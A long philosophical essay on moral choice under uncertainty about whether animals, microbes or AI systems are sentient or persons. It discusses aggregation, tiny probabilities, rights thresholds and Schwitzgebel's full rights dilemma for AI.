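Helping the humans adds 10 whether or not the creatures are sentient. Helping the creatures adds 30 if they are sentient and nothing otherwise. Someone who squares the probability values this at 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, and so helps the humans. But the world's total will be either 0 or 10 if that person helps the humans, and either 0 or 20 if they help the creatures, with equal chances in each case. Anyone who cares only about how good the world will be should therefore prefer to help the creatures.

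Helping the creatures stochastically dominates helping the humans, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Greaves and colleagues argue that purely benevolent preferences must never favour a dominated option.

Aversion to waste can also make a group do worse. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If Rio and Renzo are averse enough to waste, both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and cause some harm. If both had chosen their risky projects, they would also have been certain to save four lives, but would have caused no harm.

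Doubts about sentience could have the same effect. Suppose one theory of consciousness implies that only crabs feel, another implies that only snails do, and exactly one of the theories is true. Together, a charity for crabs and a charity for snails would be certain to help sentient animals. But each might give up because it has a 50% chance of achieving nothing.

Clatterbuck replies that this concern need not be about oneself. She imagines Jane, a major donor who moves millions of dollars from programmes against child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 0.01 probability that the insects are sentient. A bystander with no part in her decision can still object that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing. Of 1,000 possible futures, Jane's gift would improve about ten. Clatterbuck suggests that the number of possible futures that improve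 may matter in itself, as well as how much they improve.

This answers the charge of self-regard, but it does not solve the problem in the table. Helping the humans in that case improves things whether or not the creatures are sentient, so a bystander who gives enough weight to the number of futures they improve will still help the humans, even though the other option offers better prospects for the world. It is hard to see why a benevolent person should care more about improving on what would have happened anyway than about how things turn out.

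The dominance objection does not apply to Clatterbuck's original shrimp example, because neither option dominates the other. Helping the humans gives a 0.9 chance of a total of 50,000, which helping the shrimp can never reach, but it also gives a 0.1 chance of −950,000. Even so, helping the humans has a lower expected total and is riskier, so someone who cared only about the total would choose it only if they liked risk. Greaves and colleagues allow that benevolence is not all that matters, so aversion to waste can still have a place in ethics, but it is a poor guide to doing the most good.

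### Whose attitude should govern

The same ambiguity affects public policy. In a 2026 commentary on Birch's framework for precaution, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion because they can support different policies. For example, a citizens' panel might have to choose between paying for more humane slaughter of a very large number of shrimp and paying for better housing for a smaller number of pigs. Members who most want to avoid the worst outcome may choose the shrimp, while those who most want to avoid waste may choose the pigs. Żuradzki also thinks that Birch needs to explain why avoiding wrongful denials of sentience should take priority, and that the explanation should take more account of differences between kinds of case.

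The panel could follow its members' attitudes to risk, follow those of the taxpayers who fund its decisions, or try to respect those of the beings it might help. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the view that when a choice affects another person and its outcome is unknown, we should adopt that person's attitude to risk, or a cautious one if we don't know theirs.

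This view gives little guidance about shrimp. If shrimp aren't sentient, they have no attitude to respect. If they are sentient, Clatterbuck's project is certain to benefit them, so the possibility that it will be wasted is not a risk to them. The humans face no risk from this uncertainty either, since each would go without the same 40 units of welfare whether or not shrimp are sentient.

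## Very large numbers and very small probabilities

The shrimp in Clatterbuck's example outnumber the humans by 100,000 to 1, a modest ratio for small animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹, or more than a billion for every person, and microbes are even more numerous. If a rescuer adds up interests across individuals, numbers this large can outweigh human interests even when each being has far less to lose than a human, or when it is very doubtful that it feels anything.

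### The rescue centre

Sebo introduces the problem with a thought experiment in a passage from *The Moral Circle* that Literary Hub reprinted. You run an animal rescue centre, and one morning you find an elephant and an ant with life-threatening injuries. You can treat only one. Both treatments take the same time and money, so you have to decide based on which animal has more to lose if it dies.

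Then your team tells you there are now ten elephants and ten million ants, and you can treat either all the elephants or all the ants. In the last update, there are twenty elephants and twenty million ants, half of each made of carbon and half of silicon, and you can treat only one of the four groups.

At the first stage, someone who thinks the elephant has more at stake than the ant can treat it without asking whether its stake is ten times the ant's or ten billion times. At the second stage, the size of the gap matters to anyone who aggregates. There are a million ants for every elephant, so the ants come first if each has more than a millionth of an elephant's stake. Someone who refuses to aggregate still compares one elephant with one ant, and so treats the elephants even if they agree with the aggregator about how much each ant has at stake.

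The silicon animals add doubt about whether anything is at stake. Carbon-based elephants and ants share a material and an evolutionary origin, which gives the team some basis for comparing them, but the silicon animals share neither with the carbon-based ones. In this table, an elephant has 1 unit at stake if it is sentient, and an ant has 0.00001. The credences are also invented.

| Group | Number | Credence in sentience | Stake of each if sentient | Expected value |
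|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon elephants | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Carbon ants | 10,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 20 |
| Silicon elephants | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Silicon ants | 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 2 |

The carbon ants come first, although each counts for only 0.000002 of a carbon elephant. If there were 200 million silicon ants, they would come first with a weighted total of 40, even though the credence that they feel anything is only 0.02.

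### The rebugnant conclusion

The second stage generalises. Suppose that there are *H* large animals with *L* at stake each, and that each ant has *s* at stake, where *s* is tiny but above zero. If stakes add up without limit, *N* ants outweigh the large animals whenever

> *N* > *H* × *L* ÷ *s*

However many large animals there are, a large enough number of ants would have more at stake in total. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". If an ant has a millionth of what a human has at stake, a million ants have as much at stake as one human, and 8 × 10¹⁵ ants have as much as all eight billion of us. If the same figure holds for insects generally, the world's 10¹⁹ insects have as much at stake as 10¹³ humans, more than 1,000 times the human population. Weighting the insect total by a credence of 0.1 that insects feel would still leave it more than 100 times the human total.

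The title of *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) is a pun on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which concerns the creation of populations. Sebo starts with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, since each person has almost as much and the total nearly doubles. Four million with 999,998 units each seem better again. Repeating the step eventually leads to an enormous population in which everyone has a single unit. Total pleasure is far higher than at the start, but Parfit found it repugnant to prefer such a world. Sebo's version replaces this last population with ants.

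Creating ants is different from saving them, though. Some people reject Parfit's conclusion because nobody is worse off for never having existed. That reply doesn't apply at the rescue centre, where the ants already exist and will die if you treat the elephants.

The arithmetic supports saving ants only if their remaining lives are worth living. Sebo points out that many small animals have very many young, most of which die early, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure. If the injured ants faced lives like that, someone who counted only pleasure and pain would have a reason not to save them, and that reason would grow stronger with more ants.

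### Pascal's bugging

The ants in the formula certainly feel something. Sebo's other puzzle, "Pascal's bugging", concerns beings that almost certainly feel nothing.

It adapts "Pascal's mugging", a problem from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Sebo's retelling, a mugger asks for $10 today and promises $20 tomorrow. Paying him is worthwhile only if the chance that he will keep his word is above 0.5. You refuse, so he raises the offer. A bigger promise is less believable, but if he raises the sum faster than your credence falls, the expected payout eventually exceeds $10. If your credence is one in a billion, he has to promise more than $10 billion.

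A microbe doesn't promise anything, but the multiplication is the same. Suppose that a rescuer has a credence of one in a hundred million that microbes are sentient, and thinks that each would then have a millionth of a human's stake. The expected value of saving one microbe is

> 0.00000001 × 0.000001 = 10⁻¹⁴ of a human

So 100 trillion microbes count as much as one human, and 1,000 trillion count as much as ten. If all microbes are sentient or none are, a rescuer who lets ten humans die to save slightly more than 1,000 trillion microbes has a 99.999999% chance of saving no sentient being.

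The results become more extreme if each microbe, were it sentient, would have as much at stake as a human. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong remark that giving microbial life equal weight would make taking antibiotics seem monstrous. Even at a credence of one in a hundred million that bacteria are sentient, 100 million of them would together count as much as the patient.

It is less clear whether real microscopic animals outweigh humans. Sebo's candidates are nematodes, which have about 300 neurons each. He cites an estimate that there are between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons on earth, most of them divided roughly evenly among small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, or possibly belonging mainly to nematodes. An even split of the lower figure gives nematodes about 3.3 × 10²² neurons. Eight billion humans, at 86 billion neurons each, have about 7 × 10²⁰. If stakes were proportional to neurons,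 nematodes would have nearly 50 times as much at stake as humanity, and would outweigh it at any credence in their sentience above about 0.02. At a credence of one in a hundred million, they would count for far less than humanity. The puzzle therefore does not establish that nematodes come first, but anyone who weights stakes by probability and adds them up would need to do the calculation to rule it out.

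The process also has no obvious stopping point. Sebo imagines a choice between creating some number of mammals, a quintillion times as many insects, and a septillion times as many microbes. The microbes outnumber the insects by a million to one, so they come first if each has more than a millionth of an insect's expected welfare.

### Refusing to aggregate

A rescuer who never adds up claims across individuals avoids both conclusions. An elephant has more to lose than any single ant, and a human has more to lose in expectation than any single microbe, so it doesn't matter how many ants or microbes are on the other side. Regan's verdict on the million dogs rests on the same idea.

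Refusing to aggregate causes problems even when every victim belongs to the same species. If only comparisons between individuals matter, saving ten elephants is no better than saving one, and Regan needed a separate rule for such cases. Sebo, drawing on Parfit, adds that refusing to aggregate seems to imply that a future with ten very happy people is better than one with ten billion people who are merely happy.

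The refusal also protects humans only as long as no other being has more to lose, as Regan's case of the exceptional dog shows. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly find it "suspiciously self-serving" to say that humans are just above the threshold that gives them priority over every other animal, while denying that an artificial being could pass a further threshold that gave it priority over us.

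### Adding only claims that are close enough

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise called limited aggregation. A rescuer first finds the strongest claim, then adds up only the competing claims that are close enough to it in strength. On this view, saving enough people from losing a leg can take priority over saving one person's life, but curing headaches never can, however many there are.

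Voorhoeve bases the cut-off on how much people may favor themselves. Someone may save their own leg rather than a stranger's life, so a leg is relevant to a life, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. To apply this test to an ant, we imagine someone who stands to lose as little as the ant does and ask whether they may refuse to give it up to save an elephant's life. If an ant's stake is a millionth of an elephant's, they surely may not, so the ten elephants come first.

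Limited aggregation is much more plausible than refusing to add claims together at all, but it makes some choices depend on animals that nobody is going to treat. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one. An elephant has 100 units at stake, a rabbit 15 and a bee 2. The centre can treat one elephant, ten rabbits or 100 bees.

Each bee's claim is less than a tenth as strong as the elephant's, so the team ignores the bees. The rabbits' claims total 150 units against the elephant's 100, so the team prepares to treat the rabbits. Then the elephant dies. The strongest claim is now a rabbit's, at 15 units, and a bee's 2 units are more than a tenth of that, so the bees count. Their claims total 200 units, so the team must switch to the bees, although nothing has changed for the rabbits or the bees.

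A defender can accept this and say that a claim's relevance depends on which other claims are present. A more modest defence is that every alternative has odd implications too, and this one is easier to accept than letting the elephant die to save ants.

### Before or after discounting

When sentience is uncertain, a believer in limited aggregation has to decide whether claims must be close in strength before or after they are discounted for probability, and this choice can reverse the verdict about whom to save.

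Suppose we can save either a human, who would lose 100 units by drowning, or 1,000 unfamiliar creatures. Each creature has a 0.01 chance of being sentient and, if sentient, would also lose 100 units. The cut-off is again one tenth.

| Order | One creature's claim against the human's | Do the creatures' claims add up? | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare, then discount | 100 against 100 | Yes, to 1,000 × 0.01 × 100 = 1,000 | The creatures |
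| Discount, then compare | 1 against 100 | No | The human, however many creatures there are |

The case for discounting first is that a rescuer has to act on each creature's expected loss, which is 1 unit. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a great loss is then a small complaint, and small complaints should not add up to outweigh a life.

The case for comparing first is that each creature has either a claim as strong as the human's or no claim at all. The 0.01 measures the rescuer's ignorance, not the strength of any claim. This argument is strongest when each creature's sentience is independent of the others'. With a million such creatures, the rescuer can be practically certain that about 10,000 of them would lose as much as the human. Discounting first would let all 10,000 drown because the rescuer doesn't know which ones they are, which I find hard to accept. If either all the creatures are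 sentient or none is, the argument is weaker, because there is a 99% chance that none of them has a claim.

Comparing claims before weighting them by probability also needs care. Imagine a strange creature that has a 0.001 chance of being sentient and would lose 100 units if it is, and a million frogs that would certainly lose 5 units each. If the rescuer measured every claim against the creature's possible claim, the frogs' claims would be too weak to count, and one creature that almost certainly feels nothing would take priority over all of them. The rescuer should consider the two possibilities separately. The frogs' claims are too weak to count against the creature's if it is sentient, but they are the only claims if it isn't. Since the probability that it isn't sentient is 0.999, the frogs take priority.

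Whether a believer in limited aggregation compares claims before or after discounting them by probability, the microbes in Pascal's bugging cannot outweigh a human, because their stakes are tiny even if they feel. But comparing first still allows many improbable claims to outweigh a human's if each would be large enough. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that ants are sentient and a credence of 0.001 that, if they are, each ant has as much at stake as a human. The chance that ants have human-sized claims is then 0.0001, so ten million ants count for as much as 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 humans. Someone who compares before discounting can save one human over these ants only with a reason to ignore the 0.0001 chance.

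### Rounding down

One such reason would be a rule that treats very small probabilities as zero, so that the rescuer ignores every possibility below a threshold and maximises expected value over the rest. This rule excludes microbes at a probability of one in a hundred million. It doesn't avoid the rebugnant conclusion, which holds even if ants certainly feel. No sensible threshold would exclude bees either, since Duffy's median credence for them was 0.42.

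Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* starts from the problem of "fanaticism", the willingness to take gambles with tiny chances of success if the possible prize is big enough. There are two ways to defend rounding such chances down to zero. The first is that small chances don't matter even when people know exactly what they are, as in a fair lottery with a billion tickets. The second, the epistemic defence, concerns small credences that rest on little evidence. A credence of one in a hundred million in microbial sentience, for example, is a guess that could as easily have been ten times higher or lower.

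Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues for the opposite view. In one of his cases, a donor can save a life for certain or pay for speculative physics research. The research has a tiny chance of leading to computers that could support infinitely many blissful lives, so its expected value is higher. Wilkinson relies on a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs, roughly that a big enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight reduction in the chance of winning it. Repeating such trades leads from a certain benefit to a minute chance of a vast one.

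Clatterbuck replies that we might accept this principle when we know the probabilities precisely, but still think it a bad idea to apply it to very low probabilities that we are unsure about. In her view, this uncertainty gives us a "non-arbitrary way" to say when to stop trading. Her reply fits microbes well. A rescuer who knew that exactly one microbe in a hundred million was sentient would have good reason to multiply, but nobody knows how many microbes, if any, are sentient.

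This approach still doesn't tell the rescuer where to set the threshold. If it is one in a thousand, the rescuer must count a single creature with a 0.00101 credence of sentience but ignore a trillion creatures with a credence of 0.00099. A defender can say that the right threshold depends on the evidence, how bad each mistake would be and how accurate similar guesses have been, so no simple formula will capture it. But a rule about which evidence to trust also needs a cut-off, which is no less arbitrary than a cut-off for which chances to take.

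The rescuer must also decide which probability to round. Suppose each of a trillion microbes has an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being sentient. Rounding each chance down to zero gives the group no weight, even though it almost certainly contains about 10,000 sentient microbes. It would be better to round the probability that at least one microbe in the group is sentient. That probability is practically 1 here, but it would be only one in a hundred million if either all the microbes were sentient or none were.

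Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why every rule of this kind has a drawback. The first in a series of options is a rescue that will certainly save one sentient being. Each later option has ten times as many beings, but the chance that they are sentient is 99 per cent of what it was in the previous option. Each step looks like an improvement. After 2,000 steps, there are 10^2000 beings and the chance that they are sentient is about two in a billion. A rescuer can be reckless and prefer the last option to the first, or be timid and say that at some step a tenfold increase is not worth such a small loss of probability. The only alternative is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of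 goods.

Rounding very small probabilities down to zero is a form of timidity. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is less worried about the drawbacks of timidity. He argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism count against only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining difficulties too.

### Accepting the result

In his 2023 article, Sebo accepts both conclusions in theory. He assumes a hedonist form of utilitarianism and says that its supporters could avoid these conclusions by giving up hedonism, the focus on total welfare, the duty to do the most good, or fanaticism. He would rather keep the theory, though he assumes it mainly for simplicity and thinks that any theory with a duty to help others will face similar questions about small and large populations.

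Accepting such conclusions can be uncomfortable in real cases as well as in thought experiments. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change could produce a world with more small animals and more total welfare. Sebo stresses that this is only a possibility, and that the small animals might have bad lives. But if their lives were good and their total welfare exceeded that of humans and other large animals, a utilitarian would have to count climate change as good for as long as this lasted.

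He suggests a way to avoid this result. Climate change also threatens humanity's survival, and surviving humans might one day create vast numbers of happy beings beyond Earth, perhaps artificial ones. The utilitarian can then oppose climate change, but only for the sake of another very large population of very different beings.

### The human and the ants on the track

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo and Birch have confronted the implications of their principles. They ask Birch about a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. In their example for Sebo, the trolley will kill either a stranger from another country or two ants.

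The two-ant case combines four views that Sebo treats as having a real chance of being true: ants have moral standing, all beings with standing have an equal stake in life, stakes add up across individuals, and equal interests count equally whatever the species. If all four are true, the trolley should hit the human rather than the two ants, and a colony of ten million ants would outweigh a thousand humans.

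Sebo can reply that he never asserts all four. In *The Moral Circle* he stays neutral about equal weight and aggregation, and four views that might each be true could be very unlikely to all be true. Suppose the probability is 0.2 that ants feel, 0.1 that the equal-weight view is true, and 0.5 that aggregation is true, and that these are independent. The chance that all three hold is 0.01. If we weight each ant by that chance, two ants count for 0.02 of a human, so the trolley should hit the ants. But by the same reasoning, ten million ants count for 100,000 humans, so the trolley should hit the human instead, unless Sebo also refuses to weigh moral theories by their probability.

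The colony can matter as much as the neighbour even if we reject the equal-weight view. Elsewhere in their review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that insects are 10% likely to have a millionth of a human's sentience. On those figures, ten million ants count for 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 1, the same as the neighbour. They complain that Sebo never says in his book what to do in such a case. They argue that even being unsure whether the human should come first is a radical position, and that if Sebo is unsure, he should explain what the answer depends on.

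The reviewers agree that several common ethical principles threaten humanity's usual priority. One is tempted to conclude that humans don't deserve that priority, while the other would sooner replace or qualify any principle that implies this. Anyone who takes the second view has to say which principle is wrong. Rejecting equal weight is enough to justify saving one human instead of two ants. Justifying the same choice against any number of ants requires giving up unlimited aggregation or holding that an ant has nothing at stake.

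Sebo defends the first course by challenging the intuition. Every moral theory has implications that seem implausible, so he thinks we should compare whole theories before rejecting one over a single case. As with Kagan's examples, he suspects that the intuition reflects human bias, including a failure to empathise with ants or imagine large numbers. He adds that our perspective is not neutral. Much larger beings would see putting a population of humans first as a repugnant conclusion, and much smaller ones would see us as "utility monsters", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for beings whose enormous capacity for happiness lets them claim everyone else's resources.

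His practical reasons for humans to favour themselves help much less here, because the person on the track is a stranger and saving the ants only requires pulling a lever. He could still say that the human's survival might do more good in the long run. Otherwise his defence depends on how far bias explains our reaction, which differs between the two trolley cases. Failing to grasp the scale of ten million deaths could explain why people would save the neighbour rather than the colony without a second thought. It cannot explain why they would save a stranger rather than two ants, so the smaller case is better evidence against equal weight than the larger one is against aggregation.

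## Discounting rights by the chance that a being has them

In an old example, a hunter sees something move in the bushes and cannot tell whether it is a man or a deer. He should not shoot. He can lower his gun and lose at most some venison, whereas in the trolley cases somebody dies whatever anyone does.

Suppose a hunter thinks the creature in the bushes is equally likely to be a man or a deer. It is either a man with a full right not to be shot or a deer without that right. The 0.5 probability that it is a man describes only what the hunter knows, and it will become 0 or 1 if he walks round the bushes and looks. Looking would not change the status of a creature that really had half a man's claim to life. A half chance of full status therefore gives the hunter a reason to find out more before acting, which half status would not. Treating a creature of half status as half a person also gives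 it exactly what it is owed, but treating a man that way wrongs him.

### When a certain mistake is the best bet

Treating a being as half a person is a mistake whether or not it is a person, but that doesn't by itself rule out such a compromise. The philosopher Frank Jackson shows why in an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

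The same can happen with beings of uncertain status. Suppose a nurse has one bottle of painkiller and two patients, a human with toothache and a strange creature with a broken leg. The creature is equally likely to be a person, meaning a being with the same moral status as an adult human, or to feel nothing. The table shows, in invented units, how much worse each choice is than the best one.

| Who gets the painkiller | Shortfall if the creature is a person | Shortfall if it feels nothing | Expected shortfall |
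|---|---|---|---|
| The creature gets it all | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| They share it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The human gets it all | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Sharing is certain to be a mistake, but it is the best bet at any credence between 0.1 and 0.8 because a small dose removes most of the pain. If half the bottle did only half the good, sharing would fall short by 50 or 25, an average of 37.5. That is exactly midway between the averages for the other two options, so sharing could never beat both. A compromise is the best bet only when its certain shortfall is smaller than the expected shortfall of each extreme.

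Sometimes there is no compromise to choose. The hunter can't half shoot, so the 0.5 can affect only whether he shoots at all.

### Douglas and the pig

*Don't Know, Don't Kill* (Guerrero, 2007) proposes a principle for deciding whether to kill a being whose moral status is uncertain. Guerrero's example is Douglas, who wants to eat a pig because he likes the taste. Douglas has thought hard about whether pigs have a moral status that would make it wrong to kill them for food, and he still doesn't know. He has plenty of other enjoyable things to eat, but he kills the pig.

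Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame. Under Guerrero's principle, someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status is blameworthy if she kills it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. He rejects the view that people are never to blame for acting from ignorance that isn't their fault. Douglas made a reasonable effort to find out, so he is to blame only for killing while he was ignorant, not for the ignorance itself.

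Douglas would be to blame even if pigs turned out to have no such status, just as a driver who speeds through a stop light without looking is to blame even if the junction was empty. Guerrero supports this by reversing the roles. If extraterrestrials arrived who couldn't communicate with us and were unsure whether we matter, we would want them to follow the principle and would think they ought to. He also suggests a version called "Don't Know, Don't Shoot" for cases like the hunter's, where someone fires into a place that may be occupied.

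The principle depends on what counts as a good enough reason to kill. On one reading, Douglas should compare expected values. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the pig has significant status, and killing it would be 100 units bad if it does, he needs a benefit of more than 50 units. People rarely have such precise numbers, so Guerrero prefers a looser reading, on which Douglas must believe that he has decisive moral reason to kill.

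One objection is that the principle forbids too much. Someone who is 95% sure that trees have no significant moral status still doesn't know it, so she would apparently be to blame for using paper. Guerrero considers limiting the principle to people who are less than about 80% confident, though he admits that this wouldn't help someone who is very unsure about trees. He also partly accepts the result, agreeing that someone with serious doubts about trees and none about plastic should, other things being equal, take a plastic bag rather than a paper one.

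The 80% limit would be a mistake. If the same limit applied to shooting, a hunter who was 90% sure that his target was a deer would be allowed to fire. The expected value reading handles both cases better because it lets the required confidence depend on what is at stake. A 10% chance of killing a person is far too great a risk to take for venison, but it might be acceptable if the shot could stop a massacre.

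Douglas's doubt may be purely moral, unlike the hunter's, and some philosophers think that moral doubts shouldn't affect how we judge people's actions. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field uses cases like the three drugs to argue that the apparent differences between the two kinds of doubt can be explained away. But even if she is wrong, someone who is sure that a pig has the relevant status if it is sentient, but unsure whether it is sentient, is in the hunter's position.

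### Too unlikely to rescue, too likely to kill

Guerrero's principle does not give a being of uncertain moral status the same priority as one whose status is certain. In one of his cases, someone has to kill either a human infant or an organism that may have the same moral status as the infant or none. Guerrero says that she is morally required to kill the organism.

In the next table, a creature has a 0.1 chance of being a person and otherwise has no moral weight, and a better meal is worth 0.001 of a human life. The last column is for someone who applies an absolute prohibition on killing innocent persons whenever the chance that the victim is a person is 0.05 or more.

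| Act | Expected value | Guerrero's principle | Prohibition on killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to drown and save a human | Right (0.1 against 1) | Doesn't apply, since nobody kills it | Doesn't apply |
| Kill it for a better meal | Wrong (0.1 against 0.001) | Blameworthy | Wrong |
| Kill it for a heart valve that will save one human | Right (0.1 against 1) | Depends on whether saving the human is a decisive reason | Wrong |

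On the expected value principle, if the probability that a creature is a person is anywhere between 0.001 and 1, the human takes priority over it in the lifeboat, but killing it for food is still wrong. It is therefore a mistake to argue that we may eat a creature because it is too unlikely to be a person to deserve the human's place in the lifeboat. The probability needed to rule out killing it for food is much lower.

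Expected value produces this result without any special rule against killing. The top two rows differ in the size of the benefit, and on this principle it would be just as wrong to let the creature drown for a better meal. Only the bottom row isolates the difference between killing and failing to rescue. The benefit there is the same as in the top row, but someone who accepts the prohibition may let the creature drown and may not cut out its heart. This is Francione's distinction between whom we save and whom we use, extended to a being that may have no rights.

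### Two skiers

The prohibition in the table needed a threshold of 0.05, and any absolute prohibition seems to need some threshold. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that a rule against every act with any chance of killing an innocent person would forbid almost everything, while a rule against only those acts certain to kill one would forbid almost nothing. That leaves a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1.

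Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that any such threshold gives inconsistent advice. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes their case in detail. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You accept a moral theory on which you ought to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others but must not kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. You don't know whether either skier means any harm.

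Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and each skier has an independent 0.08 chance of being innocent. Each is below the threshold, so you ought to shoot the first skier and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

> 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.1536

This is above the threshold, so you ought not to shoot both. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because two risks just below any threshold will together exceed it. For example, with a threshold of 0.01 and a 0.008 chance for each skier, the combined chance is about 0.016.

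Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, answer that the threshold is consistent if the prohibition rests on what each individual can object to. The first skier can object to the 0.08 chance that you are killing him unjustly. The danger to the second skier doesn't strengthen that objection, and neither skier faces a risk of 0.1536, so you may shoot both.

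Tarsney instead answers that the prohibition applies to each choice separately. This works less well if you can stop the skiers only by shooting both with a single bullet. That single choice has a 0.1536 chance of killing someone innocent, so you must let twenty people die, even though you would be allowed to shoot the skiers one at a time if you could. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive. The appeal to individual complaints avoids this result, since each skier faces the same risk whether you use one bullet or two.

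That appeal also has a problem, which is easier to see with larger numbers. Suppose a developer wants to clear land where 1,000 creatures of unrelated kinds live, and each has an independent 0.08 chance of being a person. The work will kill about 80 persons on average, but each creature's objection can rest only on its own 0.08 chance. Huemer points out that, similarly, any workable system of criminal justice is virtually certain to punish some innocent people, yet a defendant can object only to the weakness of the evidence against him, not to the number of other trials. That makes the reply plausible as an account of rights, but something other than individual rights then has to explain why killing 80 persons is worse than killing one.

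The skiers' problem arises only if the doubts about different individuals are at least partly independent. If the 1,000 creatures belonged to one species, and either all or none of them were persons, the chance of killing at least one person would be 0.08 however many died. The threshold would then be consistent, but it would treat a 0.08 chance of 1,000 wrongful killings the same as a 0.08 chance of one.

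Even a consistent threshold has to be set somewhere. Tarsney derives one from the rule against choosing a stochastically dominated option, which aversion to waste can break. His example is a possible promise, but the argument also fits a creature that someone would like to eat. From best to worst, the outcomes are:

1. sparing a person, which fulfils an absolute duty;
2. eating a creature that is not a person, and enjoying it;
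3. sparing a creature that is not a person, and having a duller dinner;
4. killing a person.

If the creature has probability *p* of being a person, sparing it has probability *p* of leading to at least the second-best outcome, and eating it has probability 1 − *p* of doing so. At every other level where the two options differ, sparing it is more likely to lead to an outcome at least that good, so sparing it dominates whenever *p* is at least 0.5.

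This gives a principled reason for a threshold, though the threshold is very lax. Tarsney says that a judge should surely not stop worrying about punishing an innocent person because the chance of doing so is 0.49 rather than 0.51. He treats 0.5 as a minimum standard of caution, to which other principles may add. For most beings of doubtful sentience, the outcome will depend on what those principles add.

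A believer in rights could also give up absolute prohibitions and say that wrongly killing an innocent person is, for example, 50 times as bad as failing to save one. Shooting a skier who has a 0.08 chance of being innocent is then as bad, in expectation, as failing to save 4 people, and it saves ten. Shooting both skiers is as bad as failing to save 8 and saves twenty, so the advice about each skier is consistent with the advice about both. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what was distinctive about rights theories. Jackson and Smith returned to the problem in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016), and Tarsney reports that they still consider it fatal to absolute prohibitions. For beings of uncertain sentience, the weighted view seems better than an absolute one, because it keeps killing much worse than failing to rescue without making the verdict depend on whether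 a credence is 0.049 or 0.051.

### The full rights dilemma

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls a system's personhood debatable if it is reasonable to think that the system deserves the same moral consideration as a human and also reasonable to think that it falls far short. He thinks engineers may build such systems before anyone has a good theory of consciousness. The dilemma is that withholding full rights from these systems risks enslaving and killing persons, perhaps by the million, while granting full rights risks sacrificing humans for things with no interests worth the sacrifice.

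To show what is wrong with withholding rights, he supposes that a system is 15% likely to be a person and costs $10 a month to run. Its owner would rather spend the money on a streaming subscription. Deleting the system might then be morally similar to rolling a die to get the subscription, when somebody nearby will be killed if the roll is a 1.

The two acts carry about the same chance of killing a person, but they may not be equally bad. Martin Smith writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) that many philosophers think we have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. Rolling the die violates the right against risk however it lands, because there is certainly a person nearby, whereas deleting the system violates it only if the system is a person. This makes the deletion somewhat less bad than the roll, but a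 15% chance of killing someone is still far too great a risk to take for some films.

Granting full rights is also risky. In Schwitzgebel's version of the burning building, one room contains five humans and another six robots that may or may not be conscious persons. If the robots have equal rights, a rescuer ought to save them and let the five humans die. Engineers also could no longer switch off a dangerous system at will. Even testing it in a simulated world that it mistook for the real one would look like deception and an invasion of privacy.

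The obvious compromise is to multiply each right by the probability that the system has it. If that probability is 15%, six robots count for 0.9 of a human, so a rescuer choosing between them and five humans saves the humans. The rescuer would save the robots if there were at least 34 of them, and a hundred robots would count for 15 humans. Under the same rule, people could destroy a system that posed more than a 15% risk to a human life, and each system would get 15% of a vote.

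Schwitzgebel rejects this compromise because it makes the systems second-class citizens if they are persons. If they are not, as is 85% likely, humans will still die whenever enough robots are on the other side. Both points are correct, but they show only that the compromise is certain to be either unjust or wasteful, like the nurse's decision to share the painkiller. To prove it a bad bet, he would have to show that one of the extremes has a smaller expected shortfall.

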